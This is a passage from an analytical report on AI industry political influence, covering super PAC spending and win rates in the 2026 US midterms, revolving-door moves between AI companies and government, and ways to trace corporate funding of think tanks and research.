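Published totals for the whole industry vary even more. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch figures reported in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to the industry's super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups. Citation Needed's list of beneficiaries totals more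 than $207 million, but it includes $42 million for Donald Trump and $23.8 million for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that Andreessen Horowitz also funds. The $79 million figure is the best of these for comparing elections because it covers only money spent on races. It is about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending on House and Senate races reported in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

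### Anthropic's gifts and the charge of self-interest

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Sources that mention only the first gift, such as Citation Needed's October page, show half the total. Anthropic (2026) stated in July that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", so the $40 million does not belong in a total of election spending. The February announcement had not mentioned that restriction, and the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) suggested that the money would go to candidates.

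But the restriction does not fully separate the gifts from elections. Public First Action has given money to its super PACs, including $1 million on 24 February. For example, a nonprofit with $10 million from other donors might plan to spend half on education and half on elections. If a company then pays for all the education work, the nonprofit can spend the whole $10 million on elections without breaking the gift's condition. Public information does not show whether this happened at Public First Action, because its other donors and internal budget are undisclosed.

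Citation Needed notes that critics have suggested Anthropic is promoting rules that would benefit its own business. Anthropic (2026) replied in its February announcement that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It added that transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models, to avoid holding back smaller developers. That limit answers the charge that the rules would burden small firms today, but it is a weaker answer about the future because, as Ball pointed out, smaller firms eventually cross a fixed technical threshold. Anthropic also supports tighter export controls on chips and action against distillation, the practice of training a model on a competitor's outputs. Both policies would protect Anthropic from foreign competitors, whatever their value for security.

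Leading the Future's donors have a financial interest too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, and lighter rules would save AI developers money.

### The New York primary and the November results

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. According to Citation Needed, Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him. Fortune (2026) put the support at $19 million by including other groups that favour AI safety rules.

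Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI law and pledged to pursue the same AI agenda. Leading the Future achieved its stated goal of defeating Bores, and Public First lost the race, but the district still chose a supporter of the AI regulation Public First favors. In comments to The Intercept that Bot Mutiny relayed, Bores argued that the money had made AI a more prominent issue. Leading the Future may have reached a similar conclusion. A person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to run another such negative campaign, according to a news report that Encode, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, reposted.

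Stan reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Counts of the AI money behind Graham range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, depending on the date and which committees they include. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

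The advertisements often did not mention AI policy. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries in March, advertising by AI and cryptocurrency groups only occasionally alluded to their industries and focused on opposing Trump and supporting liberal policies. Winning with such advertising is not evidence that voters agree with its sponsors about AI.

### How to read a win rate

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by difficulty. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. (These add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly different from the advertised count.)

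The overall rate is a weighted average. If *s* is the share of races with a favoured candidate, *F* the success rate in those races and *C* the success rate in competitive ones, then

overall rate = *s* × *F* + (1 − *s*) × *C*.

For Fairshake, *s* is 74/92, or 80%, *F* is 100% and *C* is 10/18, or 56%, so the formula gives a success rate of 91%. Fairshake could have advertised a rate of 80% even if it had lost every competitive race. It could also have raised the rate by giving small sums to more candidates who were certain to win. Weighting the rate by money removes most of that effect. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed losing candidates.

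The AI networks' records look similar. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to CNBC. If Bores's defeat counts as a success, the network had succeeded in 26 of 27 decided races, or 96%. Public First had succeeded in 10 of 11 races, or 91%. But the race it lost, Bores's, accounted for about $13.2 million of the $20.8 million it had spent by then, so about 37% of its money had gone to successful efforts.

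*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the results of 12 competitive general-election races that news organisations had called by 4 November. AI groups had spent money on nine of them, in either the primary or the general election. The results of those nine races are sorted by group below.

| Group | Success in primaries, to July | Success in competitive general elections, to 4 November |
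|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 26 of 27 | 0 of 2 (lost South Carolina Senate, North Carolina 1st) |
| Public First | 10 of 11 | 2 of 3 (won Nebraska Senate, Colorado 8th; lost Alabama 2nd) |
| Alliance for a Better Future | — | 0 of 4 (lost Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas Senate) |
| Guardrails Alliance | — | 1 of 1 (won North Carolina 1st) |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation. They show why a combined win rate for "AI money" is meaningless. In North Carolina's 1st District, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary, and Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, so one of the two groups was bound to succeed.

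These numbers are too small to rank the groups by skill, and party explains them better than AI policy does. All seven candidates backed by AI groups who lost these races, counting Buckhout, were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Public First won in Colorado by opposing a Republican. Leading the Future might have had a better record with the same money in 2024, but that would not have made it more influential.

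Influence depends on what would have happened without the money, so even a correct win rate for competitive races does not measure it. Spending $1 million on a candidate who wins by 20 points counts as a win, though it probably changed nothing, while spending that turns an expected 10-point loss into a 2-point loss counts as a loss despite changing many votes. A better test would compare each result with a forecast made before the spending began, or with similar races where no AI group spent anything. Both comparisons are imperfect because networks choose their races for reasons that also affect the results.

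### What contributions buy

Researchers have studied direct contributions to legislators for much longer than they have studied super PACs. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of whether interest group contributions affected votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four cases, the effect was statistically insignificant or went in the wrong direction. Such effects are hard to measure mainly because groups give to legislators who already agree with them, so contributions and votes go together even if the money changes nobody's mind. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that legislators vote almost entirely according to their own beliefs and the preferences of their voters and party.

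Their title refers to an older puzzle. Candidates, parties and other groups raised and spent about $3 billion in the 2000 election cycle, while the federal government spent about $1.8 trillion in 2000 alone. If contributions could reliably buy policy, we would expect companies to have given far more. The same puzzle applies to AI. The Campaign Legal Center valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and the $79 million that AI super PACs spent is less than 0.01% of $1 trillion. The money may buy little, or a small amount may be enough to get what the donors want, perhaps because few others are spending on the same issue.

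The review is limited as evidence about AI companies for two reasons. It covers only floor votes in Congress, and a company may gain more from a changed definition in a draft or from a bill that never reaches a vote. It also predates the 2010 court decisions that made super PACs possible, which matters because a super PAC can spend $8 million against one person, while the law limits contributions to a candidate.

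There is stronger experimental evidence that donors get access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. All the prospective attendees were campaign donors, but the group mentioned this only to randomly chosen offices and described the attendees to the rest only as local constituents. Of the offices told about the donors, 12.5% made the member of Congress or chief of staff available, compared with 2.4% of the others. Across a wider group of senior officials, attendees identified as donors got meetings three to four times as often.

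Random assignment rules out the explanation that donors have more in common with the legislator. But the estimate is imprecise because only about a dozen meetings with members or chiefs of staff took place. The experiment also did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's position. An AI company's chief executive can probably get a meeting without donating, so a contribution may buy less extra access for frontier companies than for the people in the study.

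AI donors' direct contributions fit a strategy of gaining access to lawmakers. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists 20 candidates who received them in races where AI super PACs did not spend. Sixteen were incumbents, and 11 were running for seats that forecasters rated solid for one party. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, received $108,887, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, received $104,300. Neither needed help to win, so donors who wanted to change who sits in Congress would have sent the money elsewhere.

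### When unspent money matters

A super PAC can also affect policy without spending anything, by making legislators afraid that it will. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill may weigh the political benefit against the expected damage from an attack, which is the chance that the super PAC will attack multiplied by the damage an attack would do. If the expected damage is greater, the legislator drops the bill. The super PAC then has no reason to attack, so its influence doesn't appear in the spending data, and heavy spending may even mean that the threat failed.

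A super PAC can also threaten more politicians with its reserve than it could afford to campaign against. Leading the Future held $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), enough for about four campaigns the size of the one against Bores. But every member of Congress could wonder whether they would be a target. The announced size of the reserve therefore matters as much as its actual size. Leading the Future launched with a reported $100 million or so, while the large gifts in its filings for 2025 add up to about $50 million.

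Leading the Future took this model from Fairshake, and the two groups share a strategist. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, an incumbent who favoured stricter cryptocurrency rules, and $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California. According to The Argument, these defeats probably made many other candidates hesitate to propose rules the industry opposed. This is plausible but unproven, because candidates who hesitated have little reason to say so.

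The threat may have weakened since. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate in 2026, and he won anyway. White argues that much of the industry's leverage in Congress came from legislators' fear of its super PACs, and that they now have less to fear. Campaigns now also attack AI money. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, including one that criticised Buckhout for having AI super PAC support. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, and its count includes advertisements on data centres and living costs, so not all 136 races involved a response to super PACs. Still, candidates who expect to gain votes when a super PAC targets them have little reason to give in to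 it.

Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, so legislators will be making the same calculation in 2027. Researchers could look for deterrence by comparing legislators who are more and less exposed to attack. If the threat deters them, House members who face a primary within months should sponsor fewer AI bills after August 2025 than before, while senators with four years left in their terms should change less. Members also avoid controversy before an election for other reasons, which the comparison would have to account for. Interviews with the staff who draft bills could help separate those reasons from the threat of attack.

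## How can job moves between AI companies and government be measured?

Job moves between AI companies and government, usually called the revolving door, fall into three groups that need separate counts: officials who leave government to join a company, company staff who take government posts, and former officials who join lobbying firms that companies hire. Outside lobbyists do not appear on any AI company's payroll, and one lobbyist may represent several companies with different aims.

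A company that hires a former official may want their contacts or their knowledge of how government works. It may also be rewarding past decisions, in which case the effect on policy came before the move, while the official was still hoping for the job. People who move from companies into government bring technical knowledge and may also bring the industry's assumptions. A single hire can combine several of these effects. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with people from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials who worked on preventing cybercrime. According to the staffer, the exchange's representatives gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company.

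### What clients pay lobbyists for

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue as soon as the senator left office, and the loss lasted. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), found that the drop did not continue an existing trend and also followed unexpected departures. *“Revolving Door” Lobbyists* (2010), a column by the same economists, put the loss at 20%, or $177,000 a year. The lobbyists knew as much as before, so this part of their revenue depended on the senator staying in office rather than on their expertise. But revenue only measures what clients were willing to pay, and the senator may not have done anything differently.

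*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) compared the value of contacts and expertise using records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. It counted lobbyists as connected to the politicians whose campaigns they had donated to, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. Lobbying firms' reports showed 8–10% more revenue when the team included someone with a relevant connection, or about $5,000 to $6,300 on an average report of $63,200, but only 3–5% more when it included a relevant specialist. White House experience carried the largest premium, about 20%.

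Bertrand and colleagues found that expertise still mattered. Among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, about 26% of specialists belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 17% of non-specialists. This is consistent with the idea that politicians cross party lines when they want information. But when an issue became busy in Congress, the study found no rise in specialists' earnings, and generalists started lobbying on it instead.

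The same thing seems to have happened with AI. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology lobbying group, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had lobbied on technology had probably "rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. The number of former officials lobbying on AI can therefore grow quickly even if nobody has recently left government.

### Do officials favour future employers?

The best evidence that officials favour their future employers comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether to grant patents and often leave to join law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million decisions to the examiners' later jobs. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points (12.6–17.6%) higher for firms that later hired them. The office assigns applications more or less at random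 within narrow technical units, so examiners could not have produced this result by picking easy cases from a favoured firm. The gap also remained in comparisons of the same examiner's decisions across firms.

An examiner might still have seen good work from a firm and then applied to join it. Several further tests make this unlikely:

- Examiners also granted 6.2–11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work.
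- The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old universities, but examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations, which suggests that weaker applications were getting through.

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, through 284 accounting cases from 1990 to 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher in office, and lawyers who want such jobs have a reason to show their skill at prosecuting. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for SEC work, rather than the median,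 was associated with 28% higher damages, and with increases of about 7% in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive.

On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues could not observe cases the SEC chose not to bring, where favouritism would be easiest to hide, and they did not study rulemaking.

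A former official may also help an employer after the move. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a study of companies that received letters from the SEC questioning their filings. Companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of having to amend the filing than those that used other lawyers. The difference came from lawyers who had left the SEC more recently, which suggests that contacts explain it better than knowledge of the rules.

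An official testing a model built by a possible future employer might be lenient, as a patent examiner might be with a company that could later hire them. An official drafting an AI law might make it more complex than necessary, rather than weaker, because companies will want to hire someone who understands it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected the people who write the first AI rules to be "highly sought after". Nobody can yet test either possibility as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners, because that takes thousands of similar decisions by named officials. Government purchasing or export licences for AI chips might eventually provide enough decisions.

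### The records and their gaps

No single source covers all three flows, so a dataset has to combine several.

| Record | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US lobbying reports | Covered government posts that new lobbyists held in the previous 20 years | Advisers who do not register, most career posts, moves into government |
| US financial disclosures | Senior officials' outside income, investments and agreements about future jobs | Most junior staff, and many part-time advisers, who file confidentially |
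| US conflict-of-interest waivers | The official, the financial interest and the reason for allowing it | Officials who sold their investments or stayed out of the matter |
| EU and UK decisions on jobs after office | New jobs of former commissioners, ministers and some senior officials | Most junior staff, moves into government |
| Professional profiles | Job titles and dates at every level | Anything people leave out, and whether a job involved AI |

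Restrictions on former officials can delay when their moves appear in lobbying reports. Public Citizen's *Revolving Door Class of 2019* (2019) explains that former members of the House may not lobby Congress for one year and former senators for two, but they can immediately lobby executive agencies or advise other lobbyists as "strategic consultants". Someone who works as a consultant may register as a lobbyist only when the waiting period ends, so the move can appear in the reports a year or two late.

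For two years after leaving office, or three for a former president, European commissioners must tell the Commission about new jobs. In the UK, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments published its advice on former ministers' jobs until it closed in October 2025 and other bodies took over its work. These records are useful for tracking prominent people but contain little about the civil servants who draft technical rules.

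Waivers are the most direct evidence of a conflict of interest. US law bars executive-branch officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they receive a waiver, for example because the interest is too small to compromise their judgement. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, received waivers covering both fields. But the number of waivers is a poor indicator of how many conflicts exist. It falls if officials sell their shares, which removes the conflict, but also if an administration stops asking what they own.

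Counts of job moves may miss some of the ways people come to work in government. Ben Buchanan, who later advised President Biden on AI, joined the administration while Georgetown University continued to pay his salary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The government reimbursed the university each month. A count based on government payrolls could miss him, and a professional profile might show no break in his university job. Wei and colleagues' interviewees also described companies helping to fund posts inside government.

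The SEC has a more useful record because it requires former staff to file a notice when they intend to represent outside companies before the agency. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* cites a Project On Government Oversight finding that former staff filed 789 of these notices in five years. A similar rule for bodies that test or regulate AI models would record when former staff used their contacts, not only where they went to work. But it would count appearances rather than people, so one lawyer could account for dozens of notices.

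### A rate instead of a count

The number of moves rises when government employs more people on AI and when many officials leave at once. A better measure is

moves per official = officials who joined AI companies during the year ÷ officials working on AI at the start of the year.

Another useful measure is moves per departure, the share of all departing officials who went to AI companies. The figures below are invented.

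| | Quiet year | Year of a new administration |
|---|---|---|
| Officials working on AI at the start | 200 | 240 |
| Officials who left | 20 | 120 |
| Officials who joined AI companies | 6 | 18 |
| Moves per official | 3% | 7.5% |
| Moves per departure | 30% | 15% |

The number of moves triples and the rate per official more than doubles, but the companies hire a smaller share of the officials who leave. Moves increase because six times as many officials leave, so a reader who saw only the count would wrongly conclude that companies had become much keener to hire them.

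The number of job moves in Washington varies with the election cycle. LegiStorm's *Revolving Door in Congress* (2026) counted 866 members of Congress and staff who became lobbyists in 2025, up 60% from 2024. Such moves usually slow in a presidential election year and pick up afterwards, so 2021 would be a fairer comparison than 2024. The 2025 total was still a record, above the previous high of 777 in 2007. It covers every industry and does not show how much of the increase came from AI.

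The rate of job moves is hard to calculate because governments do not publish a standard count of officials working on AI. Researchers could choose a fixed list of offices, such as the White House science office, the US and UK AI institutes, the EU's AI Office and the main congressional committees, and count their staff once a year. In an office of 20 people, one extra departure changes the rate by five percentage points, so researchers would need to combine several years of data for small offices.

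For moves into government, the equivalent measure is the share of AI officials who recently worked for an AI company. Researchers have to decide what counts as recent. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, had left OpenAI in 2021, so he would count under a five-year limit but not a two-year one. The same problem arises for moves from government to companies. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new state policy staff included a former economic aide in the Obama White House, but that person came to OpenAI from Amazon.

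### The counts that exist for AI

No one has systematically counted moves in both directions between government and the frontier AI companies. The closest attempt is Beaty's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), a tracker published by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. The group counted 98 former senior Biden officials who had gone to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. In a follow-up, it put the total at over 100, with 22 at OpenAI, more than at any other AI firm.

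The tracker covers one party and only moves from government to companies, and it has no denominator. Some of the jobs may have little to do with AI, since Amazon employs former officials for many purposes. The Revolving Door Project also acknowledges that the Trump administration's staff cuts may have pushed out career officials who had planned to stay. The tracker is therefore useful as a list of people to follow, but its total cannot show whether AI companies hire more former officials than other industries do, or more than they used to.

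Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles. They found ten cases of the revolving door, six in the United States, three in the UK and one in France. In four of them, officials held a stake in a company while in office. But the frequency depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the 25 articles they had collected themselves, and in only 5% of the 75 Reuters articles they sampled from a systematic search. Counting cases in the news mostly measures what journalists, and the people who share their articles, find interesting.

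### From government to AI companies

With no good count, individual cases can only serve as examples. Several involve officials who had worked directly on AI policy or national security.

Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration included Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and Benjamin Merkel, a White House liaison to the Senate, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Buchanan became an adviser to the company. Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic aide, joined to run its work on beneficial uses of AI. She had also been the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models. A dataset that recorded only her White House job would miss that post, the most important one for a study of regulators.

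These hires may not have given Anthropic more influence. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that they had aggravated Trump officials working on AI. In June 2025 Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican to run government relations. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists linked to a party earn more when it is in power, so a hire's value can fall after their party loses an election. A dataset should record which administration a person served and which one was in office when they moved.

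By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both hiring former Trump administration officials. Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese news report, counted at least two appointed by Anthropic that year, one of them to the board, and at least three hired by OpenAI. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had hired Dean Ball, the main architect of Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team. Ball also wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. In November, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, for a new national security role two months after he left the Pentagon, according to *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit* (Carter, 2026).

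A company may hire a former official whose policies suited it without meaning the job as a reward. Ball, for example, had published views on AI regulation before entering government, so OpenAI could have wanted him for his ideas, his contacts or both. To show that a job was a reward, researchers would need evidence that the official's decisions changed as the job became likely.

Microsoft hired a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Wei and colleagues report that the company was later the only one with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. The hire may have helped the company get this access, although Microsoft was an obvious company to invite. In the UK, the former prime minister Rishi Sunak, whose government had set up the country's AI Safety Institute, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025.

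The best-known European case is Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs. O left office in 2022 and became involved with the French AI company Mistral, which started in 2023. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Two experts independently raised this case with Wei and colleagues, noting that O had been known as a critic of the technology industry. His apparent change of position suggests more about company influence than the job alone does, though France also had its own reasons to protect a national AI company. Wei and colleagues call O a co-founder, while Birhane and colleagues call him a shareholder and adviser, so a dataset limited to employees could leave him out.

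### From AI companies to government

Trump's White House recruited more from technology investors than from AI developers. Sriram Krishnan, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, served as a senior AI policy adviser, according to Common Dreams. The Revolving Door Project points to the administration's use of "special government employees", who work for government part-time or temporarily and can often keep outside jobs. They may never leave their companies, so a search for people who changed employers will miss them.

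The AI institutes recruited from developers because they needed people who could test advanced models. The UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Few people outside the companies have this experience, and a government without such staff would have to rely more on what the companies chose to tell it. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because experts spot unworkable proposals, or because they share the industry's view of what is reasonable. deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms were neither systematically tougher nor more lenient than other SEC lawyers, but their sample was small.

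Strict limits on later employment could make the shortage worse. Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism, but caution that their results alone do not justify such limits. They note that limits could discourage talented people from joining government, and that the prospect of a better job may make officials work harder. If an AI institute barred staff from joining any developer for several years after they left, its engineers would be shut out of most of the employers who want their skills. A narrower rule could keep officials from working on decisions about a company while they are discussing a job there.

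### Former officials as outside lobbyists

Lobbying reports are the best source on moves from government into AI lobbying. Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, heads AI policy at DLA Piper, a law firm whose clients include OpenAI. Richard Burr, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also works there. Bob Goodlatte, a former chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, represents Disney and the Association of American Publishers on AI, according to Bloomberg Government. He therefore does not belong in a count of the AI industry's lobbyists.

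Researchers should record each job separately, with its dates. Stewart Jeffries, for example, spent seven years as an antitrust counsel on the House Judiciary Committee, worked in-house for Google, and now runs a firm whose clients are Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber. A list of former officials would include him only once, under a single employer. With the dates of each job, researchers could count each move in the year it happened and compare his moves with the committee's work on those companies.

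## How can company funding of think tanks and research be traced?

Lobbyists have to disclose their clients, but a think tank that publishes a report on AI regulation, or a professor who advises a legislature, generally has no legal duty to name the companies that fund the work. Officials may trust think tanks and professors more than lobbyists because they appear to have nothing to gain, and a company might want their support for the same reason. But companies also fund plenty of research with no political purpose, so a grant alone doesn't show influence. Researchers also need evidence that the recipient would have acted differently without the money.

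### What record each payment leaves

| Type of funding | Public record | When it appears | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift from the company itself | Voluntary lists by companies and think tanks | Usually once a year, if at all | Exact amounts, unlisted recipients |
| Grant from a company's foundation | US tax return | Up to about two years after the grant | Companies that give without a foundation |
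| Executive's personal gift | US tax return, if a private foundation makes the gift | Up to about two years after the grant | Gifts made by other routes |
| Computing credits | Acknowledgements in papers | On publication | The credits' value |
| Fellowships and research awards | Company announcements, CVs | Often within months | Awards that nobody announces |
| Conference sponsorship | Conference websites | Around the time of the event | Exact amounts |
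| Joint posts at a company and a university | Staff profiles, author affiliations | Varies | Company salaries, unlisted affiliations |

US tax returns are the most detailed of these sources. A company's foundation must list every grant above $5,000 and name the recipient, but the returns arrive late. A foundation that uses the calendar year has until the following May to file and can extend the deadline by six months, so a grant from January 2025 might not appear until November 2026. Researchers have to search the donors' returns because the public version of a think tank's return usually omits its donors' names.

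A company that gives money directly, rather than through a foundation, does not have to say publicly who received it. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) reports that US companies gave $17.8 billion to charity in 2014, but only $5.5 billion of that went through foundations. Foundations' returns therefore cover less than a third of the total, and a company that wants to hide a gift has good reason to give it directly.

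Executives can also give under their own names. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites a report by The Intercept that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. A search for Google's grants would miss grants from his foundation. If an executive gives through a donor-advised fund, an account held at a public charity, the charity's tax return names the recipient but not the person who recommended the gift.

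Computing credits matter more in AI than in most fields because universities cannot afford the hardware for research on large models. They are also hard to value. Credits with a list price of $100,000 may cost the cloud company much less, so adding them to cash grants at that price would overstate what the company gave up, even if they were worth the full price to the researcher.

Records of fellowships and sponsorship are easier to find but incomplete. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its funding or fellowships, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). Conferences name their sponsors and often sort them into tiers. Abdalla and Abdalla found that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had at least two large technology companies among its top-tier sponsors every year from 2015, and later more than five. But researchers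 have done little work on conference sponsorship more broadly, according to *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026). Birhane and colleagues point out that some scholars draw a company salary while publishing under their university's name, so joint posts can be missing from the data.

### Who funds AI policy groups?

Most public information about frontier companies' funding of policy groups comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic announced both of its $20 million gifts to Public First Action, in February and July 2026. Google names the outside groups that receive the most money from its US policy team but doesn't publish the amounts. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, with some of the money from philanthropists. OpenAI is unusual because a nonprofit controls it and files its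 own tax returns, one of which lists a grant to Duke University for research on AI and morality.

Adding up these announcements would not give a meaningful total, because they mix research with advocacy and single payments with multi-year pledges. Companies that announce their gifts would also look more active than those that don't.

Philanthropies fund many AI safety groups, and some of these philanthropies' donors have ties to AI companies. One of the largest is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large investment round.

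These ties are a reason to record the donors' interests, but they don't make the grants Anthropic's money. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed. The donors could profit if Anthropic does well, but they could also lose money if the groups they fund win strict rules for all developers. A dataset should list the donor, the donor's investments and the recipient's policy positions separately. It should also account for differences in disclosure. Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants, but companies don't have to disclose theirs, so a count of disclosed grants will make the philanthropies look more important than they are.

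### Gifts that follow committee seats

The best evidence that companies use charity for political purposes comes from older and larger companies. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* covers 324 foundations linked to large US companies from 1998 to 2014. In one of its examples, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 in 2010 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a member of the House of Representatives. Baca sat on the Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees at the time.

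A single gift like this proves little, since Walmart may simply have liked the charity. Bertrand and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when politicians changed committees. For each company and House district, they counted how many of the company's main lobbying issues came before the representative's committees. They then estimated

ln(1 + giving) = β × ln(1 + issues covered) + controls,

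where giving is what the company's foundation gave to charities in the district during one two-year Congress, and β shows how strongly giving responds to the committee seats.

The study relies mainly on its controls to separate influence from prior agreement. One removes everything that stays constant for a given foundation and district, such as a large local office or a representative who has always been friendly to the company. Another removes changes that affect all foundations' giving to the district in the same period, and a third removes changes in a foundation's overall giving. With these controls, the study tests whether a bank's foundation, for example, increases its giving in a district after the representative joins a committee that matters to the bank.

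A 1% increase in the issues covered went with a 0.04% increase in charitable giving and a 0.64% increase in contributions from the company's political action committee (PAC) to the representative. Both charitable giving and PAC contributions fell when a representative left the House and recovered as the successor gained seniority.

Bertrand and colleagues used the two responses to estimate how much charity is political. They assumed that all PAC money is political and that a committee seat increases the usefulness of both kinds of giving equally. If all charity were political too, it would respond as strongly as PAC money, so the political share is 0.040 ÷ 0.637, or 6.3%. That share of all corporate giving in 2014 comes to about $1.13 billion, equal to 35% of federal lobbying spending that year.

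The dollar figure is much less certain than the pattern. If a committee seat raises the value of PAC money twice as much as it raises the value of charity, the share doubles to 12.6%. The estimate also assumes that direct gifts, which nobody can observe, follow the same pattern as foundation gifts. The study did not test whether the politicians did anything in return.

### Grants followed by comments

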